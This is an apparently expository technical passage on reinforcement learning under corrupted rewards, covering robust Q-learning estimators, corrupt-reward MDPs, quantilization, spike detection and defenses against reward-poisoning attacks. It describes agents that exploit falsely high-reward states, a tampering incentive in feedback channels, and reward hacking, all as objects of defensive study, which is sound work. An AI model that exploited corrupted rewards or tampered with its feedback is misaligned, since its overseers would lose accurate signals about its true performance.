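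For a learner of this kind, the conversion to true reward gives the missing result directly: a regret of order √T against arbitrary observed rewards becomes √T + 2C in true reward. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, state a bound with explicit constants, which makes it possible to calculate the result for the machine. Their method gives each policy a weight that falls with its expected losses, and only rarely switches policy. Its expected regret against K candidate policies is at most

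(4 + 2τ²)√(T log K) + log K.

For the machine, K = 2 and τ is about 1.09, so the bound is about 5.3√T + 0.7. A budget of C = 20 adds 2C = 40, and the total falls below 0.1T after about 3,600 steps. This assumes that observed rewards stay between 0 and 1 and that the attacker chooses them without reacting to the operator.

The large improvement over 7.7 × 10¹⁵ steps requires the operator to know the transition probabilities, and the meter to show the reward for running fast even when the machine runs slow. The theorem also covers transitions that change arbitrarily, if the learner sees them after each step and all policies keep mixing quickly. The method becomes impractical when there are many candidate policies, because it updates a weight for each one.

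### The missing bound for continuing tasks

There seems to be no published average-reward regret bound of order √T + C for a learner that has to discover the transitions and sees only the rewards of its own actions.

If the learner knows C and only the rewards are corrupted, a modified UCRL should achieve such a bound up to a logarithmic factor. The following calculation extends UCRL's existing proof and is not a published theorem. After N observations of an action's reward, corruption totaling C can shift their average by at most C/N. UCRL can widen each reward interval by C/N to keep the true task within the intervals. On each later step, the reward that UCRL assumes can then exceed the true reward by up to 2C/N more than it could without corruption.

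The doubling rule limits the sum of these excesses. While UCRL follows one policy, a pair with N earlier visits receives at most N new ones. Each doubling of the visits therefore adds at most 2C to the regret, and a pair's visits can double at most log₂T times. The extra regret over the whole run is at most

2C × SA × (1 + log₂T).

For the machine with C = 20, this term is about 3,300 over a million steps. UCRL's ordinary bound is so much larger that the total bound still becomes informative after about 210 million steps, as it does without corruption. The argument also holds against an attacker who sees each action, where C counts only the changes actually made. The episodic learners that Wei, Dann and Zimmert run side by side have a similar term, proportional to SA × C.

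An unknown C is harder to handle, because the episodic solution switches between learners at every reset. In a continuing task, which has no resets, each switch can add regret of up to about D, the time needed to reach a better state. Switching only every √T steps would limit this added regret to about D√T in total. But an attacker could then concentrate its false rewards in a few of these long blocks, and a proof would have to show that the robust learners can tolerate this.

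## What can a learner do when a fixed share of rewards is always false?

When every reward has the same chance ε of being false, an ordinary Q-learner settles on wrong values because new false rewards keep arriving as fast as the effect of old ones fades. The attacker controls how wrong these values are. A learner that limits the influence of extreme observed rewards can keep the error in each mean reward to roughly σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the random noise in the true rewards, and no learner can do better in the worst case. The published theorems are stated in terms of errors in discounted values. These errors grow without limit as γ approaches 1, even though the error per step stays the same.

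### Convergence to the wrong task

Suppose a state-action pair has a true mean reward r, and the attacker's false rewards for it average z. The mean observed reward is then

(1 − ε) r + ε z.

Maity and Mitra (2024) prove in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* that discounted Q-learning with suitably shrinking step sizes converges, with probability one, to the solution of the task with these altered rewards. More data therefore brings the learner closer to the wrong answer. The same reasoning applies to Differential Q-learning, because its convergence theorem also covers the altered task.

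The paper's example has five states. In the first state, going left earns 1 and going right earns −1, and both moves lead to equally good positions. If 1% of rewards are false (ε = 0.01), an attacker can swap the two mean rewards by reporting −199 for left and 199 for right. If the false readings are −1,199 and 1,199, left appears to earn −11 on average and right 11. The error can be arbitrarily large because the false readings have no limit.

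In the two-state machine, the operator prefers slow to fast only if slow's mean reading is above 0.6. If one slow reading in a hundred is false, a false value below about −11.3 reverses the ranking. The operator then loses 0.1 per step for as long as the attack lasts.

Policy evaluation, which estimates the value of a fixed policy, fails in the same way. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) shows that an attacker can steer TD(0), the standard algorithm for this problem, to any value function the learner's model can represent. The learned values are an average of the true values, weighted 1 − ε, and the values implied by the false rewards, weighted ε. With ε = 0.001, the false rewards would have to average about −599 to make slow appear to earn 0 per step instead of 0.6.

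### Medians, noise and the square root of ε

If the true rewards contain no noise, the learner can take the median of its readings for each state-action pair. Accurate readings of a pair are all the same number, and they are in the majority because ε is below one half, so the median is exactly right once the learner has enough readings, as Maity and Mitra point out. Even with ε = 0.4, false readings make up half or more of a sample of 100 only about 3% of the time, and almost never in a sample of 1,000. The two-state machine's rewards are fixed, so an operator who uses medians can recover them even if an attacker falsifies 40% of the readings.

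Noise makes this harder, because a genuine reward can also be extreme. The median of noisy rewards may differ from their mean, and the average reward depends on the mean. For example, an action that gives a reward of 100 once in fifty steps and 0 otherwise has a median reward of 0 and a mean of 2.

The 2025 policy-evaluation paper uses an estimator called the median of means, which divides the readings into buckets, averages each bucket and takes the median of those averages. Each false reading can spoil only one bucket, and there are at least about 12 times as many buckets as expected false readings. The false readings therefore spoil at most about one bucket in twelve, which is too few to move the median very far.

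This protection limits a bucket to about 1/(12ε) readings, or 8 when ε = 0.01. The average of a bucket that size has a standard deviation of about σ√(12ε), or 0.35σ for 8 readings. If the noise is lopsided, the median of the bucket averages can differ from the true mean by up to that amount. More data add buckets but do not make them larger, so an error of order σ√ε remains.

If the noise is normal and ε = 0.01, clipping readings at the 12th and 88th percentiles limits the remaining error to about 0.02σ. This is much smaller than the σ√ε = 0.1σ that applies when rare, very large rewards make up much of the mean.

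### Robust Async-Q

Maity and Mitra build a robust estimate of this kind into discounted Q-learning. In their algorithm, Robust Async-Q, the agent follows a fixed random policy that sometimes tries every action. After each step, it does the following:

1. It adds the observed reward to a list of all past rewards for that state-action pair.
2. It computes a trimmed mean of the list. Half of the readings set a low and a high cutoff. In the other half, the agent moves every reading beyond a cutoff to that cutoff, and then averages them. For a long list and ε = 0.01, the cutoffs are at about the 12th and 88th percentiles, so a reading of −1,000,000 counts no more than a reading at the 12th percentile.
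3. It compares the result with a threshold. If the trimmed mean is larger in size than the threshold, the agent uses 0 instead.
4. It makes the usual Q-learning update with this filtered estimate, r̂, in place of the latest reward:

Q(S, A) ← (1 − α) Q(S, A) + α [r̂ + γ max Q(S′, a)].

The threshold protects against rare failures of the trimmed mean, which is accurate only with high probability. It is zero during an initial waiting period, so the agent ignores all rewards until it has tried every pair several times. The threshold then jumps to a high value and shrinks towards a constant as data accumulate. With high probability, it never rejects an estimate after the waiting period.

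Suppose the operator of the two-state machine chooses slow and fast equally often in the Good state. In a run of a million steps with a failure probability of 5%, the waiting period lasts about 3,900 steps. If the operator chooses slow only 1% of the time, the waiting period lasts about 240,000 steps.

The threshold depends on limits on the mean rewards and the noise, which the agent may not know. A second version replaces these limits with a power of the step number, such as t⁵, which passes 1,000 by the fourth step and soon exceeds any realistic limit. Both versions still need an upper bound on ε and the visit rate of the least-visited pair. The formula for the cutoffs also requires 12ε to be below one half, so ε must be below about 0.04, although the corruption model allows any ε below 0.5.

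Because the agent never stops trying any action, a false reading cannot make it permanently abandon a good one. The guarantee therefore concerns what the agent has learned by the end of the run and does not limit the reward it loses by exploring.

### The error bound and the least-visited pair

Let λ be the share of steps on which the agent uses its least-visited state-action pair, and let B be the larger of σ and the limit on mean rewards. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a starting error that shrinks as 1/T, the largest error in any value after T steps is at most

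B / (λ^1.5 × (1 − γ)^2.5 × √T) + σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)).

The first term shrinks with more data and would be there even without an attacker. The second term is the lasting effect of the false rewards, and it does not depend on how large those rewards are.

Dividing by λ makes the second term much larger when some pairs are rare. If the operator tries slow on only one step in 200, this multiplies the term by 200. The factor arises because the proof counts a reward error against every pair on every step, although the agent updates only one pair at a time.

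The basic theorem assumes that each state is drawn independently from the long-run distribution, but successive states in a single stream are dependent. To handle this, Maity and Mitra use only every τ-th step, where τ is the mixing time multiplied by a logarithm of T. This multiplies the first term by √τ and leaves the second unchanged.

In a million-step run of the two-state machine, the operator who chooses slow and fast equally often would use one step in 52. If transitions between Good and Worn were 100 times rarer, the operator would use about one step in 3,000, which gives some 330 usable readings for the whole table. The trimmed mean needs nearly 8,000 readings of each state-action pair before its two cutoffs are in the right order. Slow mixing can therefore make the learner wait a very long time to reach its lasting error, though it does not increase that error here.

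### Batches and false next states

BR-Async-Q, the method in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), removes λ from the lasting error. It divides the run into batches and keeps the value table fixed during each one. At the end of a batch, it computes a trimmed mean of the rewards for each state-action pair and updates the whole table once. The lasting error from false rewards falls to order σ√ε/(1 − γ), which matches the best any learner can achieve.

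The theorem applies only to long runs. The number of batches is about 2 log T/(1 − γ), and each batch must be long enough to include many visits to every state-action pair. For the two-state machine with slow and fast tried equally often, the theorem requires about 15 million steps at γ = 0.99 and about 200 million at γ = 0.999.

The method also tolerates false reports of the next state. If these occur with probability ε′, they add a lasting error of order Bε′/(1 − γ)². During a batch, the learner records the table's value for each reported next state, clips it to the range of possible values, and averages the clipped values. A false report can thus shift a sample by at most the width of that range.

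This part of the result has little relevance to a single unbroken stream. In the model, the agent always sees its current state correctly, and only the report of the next state can be false. In a single stream, the next state becomes the current state one step later, so the agent could wait and correct the report. It can't do this in the theorem's setting, where a fresh state is drawn at every step. Maity and Mitra expect their analysis to extend to a single stream if the learner skips steps, but they do not prove it in that paper.

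Both asynchronous methods assume that the attacker can choose what to inject but not when. If an attacker could choose which 1% of all steps to falsify, and an operator tried slow on only 0.5% of steps, the attacker could falsify every slow reading, and neither a median nor a trimmed mean would help. The 2024 paper does let the attacker choose when to inject, but its learner receives a reading for every pair at every step from a simulator, so no more than the allowed share of any pair's readings can be false.

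### The limit for any learner

Maity and Mitra prove that for every learner there is a task in which, with probability at least 1/4, the learner's error is at least of order σ√ε/(1 − γ). This holds for any amount of data, even if the learner sees rewards for every state-action pair at every step.

The proof uses two tasks that look identical under attack. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first gives a reward of 10 on about 0.25% of steps and 0 otherwise, for a mean of about 0.025. The second gives −10 equally often and 0 otherwise, for a mean of about −0.025. The attacker adds false readings so that, in both tasks, the learner sees 10 on 0.5% of steps, −10 on 0.5% and 0 on the rest. The learner can't tell the two tasks apart however much data it collects, so any estimate of the mean reward is wrong by at least 0.025 per step in one of them. At γ = 0.99, this is an error of 2.5 in the discounted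 value.

Each task in this proof has one state and one action, so an error in the learner's reward estimate cannot make it choose the wrong action. The theorem shows that a learner cannot always know how much reward it will receive, but does not establish whether it can find the best action.

A small change to the construction shows that the best action can be hidden too. The following calculation applies it to the two-state machine and is not a published theorem. Keep σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, and suppose slow now pays a noisy reward:

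| | Usual slow reward | Rare reward, on about 1% of slow steps | Mean slow reward | Average reward of slow | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0.619 | 10 higher | 0.72 | 0.60 | slow |
| Machine B | 0.619 | 10 lower | 0.518 | 0.43 | fast |

The attacker's false readings are all 10 below the usual reward on machine A and all 10 above it on machine B. On either machine, the operator sees 0.619 on 98% of slow steps, a reading 10 higher on 1% and a reading 10 lower on 1%. Fast always gives a reward of 1, for an average of 0.5. Choosing slow loses about 0.07 per step on machine B, and choosing fast loses 0.1 per step on machine A. When only slow's reward is in doubt, an attacker can create this ambiguity whenever ε exceeds about 0.0036.

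Maity and Mitra credit Kapoor and colleagues with a related lower bound for bandits, under which worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to εT.

### Experiments

All the published tests use discounted or episodic tasks. The main test of Robust Async-Q used a grid task with 25 states and 10 actions. True mean rewards lay between 0 and 10, and the attacker shifted corrupted rewards by −10,000. Averaged over 100 runs with ε between 0.001 and 0.01, ordinary Q-learning made large errors, while the robust version settled near the correct values. In a separate test with no attacker, rare extreme rewards alone disrupted ordinary Q-learning, but the robust version remained stable.

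Maity and Mitra also tested three standard games with ε between 0.1 and 0.3. In one, CliffWalking, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 per step and 100 for a fall. The attacker replaced some of the penalties for falling with rewards of up to 100,000. These false rewards could make training results look excellent while the agent's behavior got worse, so the researchers judged the learned policies on accurate rewards. The robust method was again less affected than ordinary Q-learning.

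BR-Async-Q likewise stayed near the correct values on a grid task with 100 states and 40 actions, under false rewards of −1,000,000 and random false next states. It was compared only with ordinary Q-learning, so the experiment does not show whether batching improves on Robust Async-Q in practice. In the test of batch length, batches lasted from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, an average of 0.25 to 2.5 readings for each of the 4,000 state-action pairs. The theorem would require batches of more than five million steps.

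A trimmed mean can easily resist these attacks because the false readings are thousands of times larger than any plausible reward. None of the experiments includes the attack from the lower-bound proof, which uses false readings that look like genuine rare rewards. The artificial tasks also used discount factors of only 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so they provide little evidence about long horizons.

### Discount factors close to 1

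The next table shows the lasting errors for σ = B = 1 and a corruption probability of 0.01, leaving out constants. The per-step figures are the value errors multiplied by 1 − γ.

| γ | Value error from false rewards, σ√ε/(1 − γ) | Per step | Value error from false next states, Bε′/(1 − γ)² | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 |

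False rewards reduce the learner's average reward per step by the same amount at every discount factor γ. This is because most of the growth in the value error is a constant added to every state's value, which doesn't affect which action the learner chooses, just as adding a fixed offset to every reward doesn't.

A guarantee on total values doesn't show this. In the two-state machine, slow is better than fast by only 0.2 in relative value, so knowing each value to within 10 or 100 is not enough to tell which is better. By a standard result, an agent acting on values wrong by up to x loses at most 2x per step. For γ = 0.99, where x is 10, that bound allows a loss of 20 per step on a machine whose reward never exceeds 1.

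The 2Δ bound on reward errors is far better. With Δ = 0.1 and known transitions, it limits the loss to 0.2 per step at any γ. This still does not guarantee the right choice for the machine, because reward errors can change its ranking unless Δ is below 0.06.

The constants in the theorems make the guarantee weaker still. Maity and Mitra use a constant of about 100 for the trimmed mean, so with σ = 1 and ε = 0.01 the guaranteed bound on the error of a reward estimate is 10 rather than 0.1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.06 would require ε to be smaller than one in 2.7 million. The trimmed mean usually does much better than this, as the calculation for normal noise indicates.

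The first term of the bound for Robust Async-Q also grows as γ rises. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the term by about 316, or by about 32 when it is measured per step, so the learner needs about 1,000 times as many steps to reach the same per-step accuracy.

The bound on the loss per step from false next states grows because it allows each false report to change the value of the future by the full range of discounted values. In an average-reward task, the span limits this change instead. False next states that occur with probability 0.01 could therefore shift the machine's estimated average under slow by at most 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012.

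### An average-reward version

There seems to be no published average-reward version of Robust Async-Q or BR-Async-Q. For a fixed policy, however, the main ingredient already exists. The median-of-means theorem in Maity and Mitra's policy-evaluation paper covers noisy, corrupted readings from a single stream. They remark that applying it directly to the observed rewards would estimate Σ μ(s) r(s), which is the policy's average reward. They did not use it this way, because discounted values require more than that one number. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error after N steps is

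M × (√ε + √(τ/N)),

where M is the larger of σ and the limit on mean rewards, and τ is again the mixing time multiplied by a logarithm. The lasting part contains neither 1/(1 − γ) nor the visit rate of the rarest state.

A learner with a few candidate policies could run each for a long block and keep the one with the highest estimated average reward. If every estimate is wrong by at most x, the chosen policy's true average is within 2x of the best candidate's. This is practical only in small tasks, such as the two-state machine.

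A learner could also estimate the mean reward of each state-action pair with a trimmed mean, estimate the transitions from accurate observations, and plan for the highest long-run average reward under those estimates. As long as it keeps trying every pair, its transition errors shrink to zero, and its long-run loss in average reward is at most twice the largest error in its reward estimates. This argument combines known results, but nobody seems to have published it as a theorem with a rate of convergence.

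A robust form of Differential Q-learning would need a new proof, because the proofs for the discounted case rely on discounting to shrink errors, and this effect disappears when γ reaches 1. The 2026 convergence rate for average-reward Q-learning could be a starting point. It requires the learner to update every state-action pair in every round, which BR-Async-Q already does at the end of each batch.

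## What if some states always pay falsely?

If a state gives the same false reward on every visit, an agent can't discover the error by visiting it again. Without assumptions about which rewards can be false, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest loss possible. An agent can do much better if it can learn about a state from elsewhere, if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, or if false rewards stand out from those nearby. If an attacker chose the false rewards while changing as little as possible, the agent can also infer what the true rewards could have been, but this defense has no guarantee if the attacker had other aims.

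Suppose the two-state machine's meter jams at 1 whenever the machine is Worn. Every reading in Worn is then 1, so the mean, median and trimmed mean are also 1. Running the machine slow appears to earn 0.77 per step and running it fast appears to earn 1, so the operator runs it fast and never sees any sign of a mistake in the readings.

### The corrupt-reward model

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the corruption function stays fixed and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent always knows its state, but not which of many possible tasks it faces. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret, measured in true reward, across these tasks over t steps of one unbroken run.

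Their "no free lunch" theorem applies when every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Any agent's worst-case regret is then at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

The proof pairs each task with a mirror image, in which a state that truly pays r pays 1 − r instead. A different corruption function makes the observed rewards identical in both. The agent cannot tell the two tasks apart, so it behaves the same way in each. If it collects a true total of G over t steps of the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image. Let G_max and G_min be the best and worst totals that any policy could collect in the original. The agent's regret is

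G_max − G in the original, and (t − G_min) − (t − G) = G − G_min in the mirror image.

These add up to G_max − G_min, so one of them is at least half of that. Applying the argument to the task with the widest gap between best and worst proves the theorem.

In the mirror image of the two-state machine, slow earns 0.4 per step and fast earns 0.5. An operator who always runs slow loses 0.1 per step on this machine, and one who always runs fast loses 0.1 per step on the original. Tossing a coin once to choose between the two policies gives an expected loss of 0.05 per step on either machine.

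### Limited corruption

To get beyond this result, Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They do not limit the size of the errors, because a shower that shows the maximum reward but brings no real benefit has an error of almost 1.

They also make the task easier by letting the agent reach every state and stay there for as long as it chooses, and by making high rewards common. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

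Even so, two natural agents can lose almost everything. The first maximizes observed reward. The second assigns a probability to each possible task, updates these probabilities using observed rewards as evidence, and maximizes expected true reward. With n risky states, of which only two are corrupt, both agents can lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, or 0.99 when n = 100.

In the proof, the agent can move to any risky state in one step. After visiting them all, the second agent settles in the state it estimates to be best. But the same readings would appear in a task where that state has a true reward of 1/n and the state with the lowest reading has a true reward of 1. Since the agent cannot check either reward, it stays where it is.

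This is a worst-case result. If the second agent's initial probabilities are accurate, no other agent does better on average. The theorem also requires those probabilities to favor one state over all others, so it does not cover some very even distributions. It shows that reasoning about corruption does not protect an agent when its initial beliefs are wrong and nothing can correct them.

### Staying in a corrupt state

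A corrupt state does more harm the longer the agent can stay in it. If a state's observed reward is 1 but its true reward is 0, an agent that stays there will observe a perfect average reward while its true average is 0.

The ordinary two-state machine limits this harm, because a repair takes two steps on average. With the meter jammed at 1 in Worn, the operator runs fast and loses 0.1 per step. If the operator could also leave a worn machine unrepaired, doing so would appear to earn 1 per step, the same as running fast. With the meter jammed at any value above 1, never repairing would look best, and the loss would rise to 0.6 per step.

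Resetting the task at regular intervals interrupts the agent's stay in a corrupt state, but the agent goes back each time. If the corrupt state is 5 steps from the starting state and each episode lasts 100 steps, the agent can spend about 95% of its time there. Resets protect the agent only if episodes are too short to make the trip worthwhile.

In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in eight-step episodes on a grid of 25 cells. The true rewards rise from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal, but two corners show 11 instead of their true 6. Even in such short episodes, the agent learned to go straight to one of these corners. Its reward totals imply that it spent five of the eight steps there, earning a true total of 48 instead of the possible 64, a loss of 25%. The loss would rise to 40% if the run never ended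 and the agent could stay in any cell, because it would earn 6 per step in the corner instead of 10 at the goal.

### Feedback from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so if the observed reward is too high, the agent has no other evidence to correct it. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can also receive information about other states. On each step, the agent sees a report of the reward in a randomly chosen state, which may be far from its current one.

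They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the report. An agent with a wet sensor may get false reports about every state, but it gets accurate ones once it leaves the shower. The agent can then learn all the true rewards if, for every state, it can get reports from either

- at least one state that it knows is safe, or
- more than 2q states, so that accurate reports outnumber false ones.

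If the operator of the two-state machine knows that the meter is reliable in Good, one report from Good about Worn is enough to reveal the jam. Without a known safe state, the operator would have one report from Good that the reward in Worn is 0 and another from Worn that it is 1, and couldn't tell which was false.

The expected time to learn all the rewards is at most 4D × A^(2D) × S³ steps, where D is the diameter and A and S are the numbers of actions and states. That is 1,024 steps for the machine. With two actions and a diameter of 20, the factor A^(2D) alone exceeds a trillion. However, the proof uses an agent that explores at random, and one that explores deliberately should be much faster. Once the agent knows the rewards, it can run UCRL as if there had been no corruption. The false rewards add only a fixed amount to its regret, so its average regret per step tends to zero.

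Careful human evaluations given in a safe place, such as the laboratory, can meet the condition. So can stories that describe many situations and reach the agent in many states. Watching an expert is less reliable, because an expert's actions mainly reveal the value of nearby states. None of these methods corrects the error if a human misjudges a state the same way wherever the agent asks.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies a similar idea to actions. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, asks for feedback on one, and carries out the other after receiving that feedback. If it then tampers with the feedback channel, the inflated ratings are no more likely than before to be about tampering, so training does not reinforce it.

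### Random choice among good states

When no outside information is available, an agent can avoid relying on the single state that looks best. Everitt and colleagues adapt Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilization. The agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least a threshold u, picks one of them at random and stays there.

If high rewards are common enough, at least (1 − u)S states reach the threshold, and at most q of them are corrupt. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

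u × (1 − q / ((1 − u)S)).

The best threshold is u = 1 − √(q/S), which limits the loss to 1 − (1 − √(q/S))² per step. The limit is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt and 0.36 if 4% are.

Choosing a state at random helps because the corrupt states are often the ones a maximizer prefers. Random exploration does not have the same effect, because it chooses actions at random. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one. An agent that picks an action at random ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, but an agent that picks one of the two states at random ends up there only half the time.

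If the agent cannot stay in one state, it has to choose between policies, and many policies with a high observed average reward may get it from the same corrupt state. The general method therefore measures each state's contribution to a policy's observed average, which is μ(s) times the observed reward. It assigns separate groups of states to different policies and favors policies whose reward comes from many states. Everitt and colleagues describe this version as unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every policy.

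For the machine with the jammed meter, the general method with a threshold of 1 selects fast, the wrong policy. But fast is the safer choice for an operator who knows only that one of the two states may be corrupt. Fast earns 0.5 whether the true reward is 0 in Worn or in Good, while slow earns 0.6 in the first case but only 0.17 in the second.

Everitt and colleagues tested random choice in a continuing task on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile shows a reward of 1, but its true reward is 0. One to four goal tiles give a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles give 0.1. The table lists the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

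| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning that favors higher-valued actions (softmax) | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Random choice, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Random choice, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Random choice, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 per step in each case, so its failure was not visible in its own records. Random choice did far better on average, but each run's outcome depended heavily on which tile the agent picked.

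The results with one goal tile do not fit the theory. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so each should leave only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. Choosing evenly among these tiles would earn about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The measurements with two and four goal tiles are close to these figures, but those with one goal tile include 0.133 and 0.049, far below 0.45. The program probably did not choose evenly between the two tiles in that case, and the paper does not explain the difference.

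Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested a version of quantilization that imitates the highest-scoring human demonstrations of a task. If an agent chooses at random from the best 10%, no behavior can be more than ten times as common as in the full set, so any hidden harm can be at most ten times its original level. This guarantee is useful only if there is a limit on how far the score can understate true performance. In three simulated tasks, Carey's agents all did better than agents that maximized the score. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two tasks, and in the third, only the strictest selection, the top 1%, did substantially better than imitation.

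Random selection also appears in work on language models. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares two ways of choosing among n candidate answers with an imperfect reward model. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, always picking the highest-scoring answer makes exploitation of those errors grow without limit as n increases. With a randomized choice, the exploitation approaches a finite level.

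### Detecting spikes

Mancuso and colleagues detect corrupt states by comparing them with their neighbors. Their method needs a distance measure under which the true rewards of any two states never differ by more than the distance between them. In their grid, a corner with an observed reward of 11 and an adjacent cell with a reward of 6 break this rule, because the rewards differ by 5 and the cells are one step apart.

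The algorithm counts how often each state breaks the rule, then marks states as corrupt, starting with those that have the most violations, until the remaining states are consistent with each other. This finds every corrupt state if each one conflicts with more accurate states than the total number of states that any accurate state conflicts with. The agent then replaces each false reward with the lowest value that nearby accurate rewards allow. If some truly optimal policy avoids all the corrupt states, the agent can still learn an optimal policy.

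With this method, the agent earned the full 64 on the grid instead of 48. It needed 57,000 episodes, compared with about 31,000 for an agent that saw the true rewards. On a second grid, with corrupt cells on the way to the goal, it also reached 64 but took about twice as many episodes as the agent with true rewards.

Someone has to supply the distance measure, and the method would miss a false reward that is similar to the rewards of nearby states. Genuine rewards can also change sharply between neighboring states. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, a goal tile pays 0.8 more than an empty neighbor and the corrupt tile appears to pay 0.9 more, so only a distance measure tuned to that small difference could separate them. The method also fails on the two-state machine, because if two states conflict, each has one violation.

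### Working backwards from an optimal attack

An attacker who rewrites a task's reward table also creates errors that repeat on every visit. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic base their defense on the assumption that the attacker installs its target policy, with margin m, using the smallest possible sum of squared changes to the rewards. The agent knows the transitions and sees the whole poisoned table before it plans, so it can identify the target as the policy that looks best.

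An attacker that minimizes its changes lowers a rival policy's score to exactly m below the target's, so any neighbor at exactly that distance is a suspect. For each suspect, the attack may have lowered the rewards for whatever the suspect does more often than the target and raised the rewards for whatever it does less often, in proportion to the difference in time spent. The agent doesn't know how large these changes were, so it looks for the policy with the highest observed score among those whose score would not fall if the changes were reversed, whatever their size. That policy's true score is then at least as high as its observed score. Standard software can find this policy quickly.

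The theorems cover only discounted reward in ergodic tasks without episodes. This calculation applies the method to the two-state machine under average reward, where a policy's score is also a weighted sum of rewards. To install fast with m = 0.05, the attack that changes the rewards least makes them appear to be about 0.602 for slow, 1.071 for fast and 0.047 for repair. Slow then appears to earn 0.509 per step and fast 0.559. The defense chooses slow about 52% of the time in Good and earns 0.539 per step in both true and observed reward. In true reward, an undefended operator earns 0.5 and the best policy earns 0.6. If the readings had been genuine, the defense would have earned 0.02 less per step than fast.

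In one of the paper's examples, a four-state chain, the best policy scores 0.34, the attacker's target −0.42 and the defense 0.03. If actions do not affect the next state, the defended agent loses at most about half as much as an undefended one, plus an amount that depends on m and the number of states. In general, no defense can reduce that half much further. In tasks where actions affect the next state, the defended agent can lose more than an undefended one.

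The guarantee also depends on what the attacker minimizes, as Banihashem and colleagues show in the 2023 journal version:

| What the attacker minimizes | Is there a guarantee? | Can the agent compute the best defense efficiently? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of absolute changes | Yes | Yes |
| One of a family of measures that includes these two, but the agent doesn't know which | Yes | Probably not |
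| Largest single change | Not for some poisoned tables | Probably not |
| Possibly nothing | No | – |

In the last case, the poisoned table carries no information about the true rewards.

An attacker can also defeat the defense by using a larger margin than the agent expects. If the meter shows 0.50 on slow steps and is otherwise accurate, slow appears to earn 0.083 less than fast. An operator who expects a margin of at most 0.05 concludes that nobody has tampered with the meter and always runs fast. An agent that expects too large a margin, however, may abandon a policy that really is best. Small random errors in the poisoned table also hide which rivals are at exactly the margin. In simulations, a looser test for suspects helped with such errors but could lower performance when there were none.

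In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the agent learn which margin to expect. An attacker and a defender play T rounds, each a complete discounted task, and the attacker adapts to the defender's earlier choices. The defender's regret against the best fixed setting grows only as √T, while defenses that ignore how the attack works can have regret proportional to T. But the defender learns its policy's true score after every round, and an agent with only a corrupt reward channel could not learn that score.

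More recent work on faulty rewards replaces the assumption that an attacker corrupts rewards sparingly with other assumptions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes a known degree of correlation between the observed and true rewards, and trains a policy for the worst reward function consistent with that correlation. In five simulated settings, its policies had better worst-case reward than those trained with ORPO, an earlier method. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the reward function. It gives a condition under which a policy that beats a trusted reference policy on the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference on the true reward.
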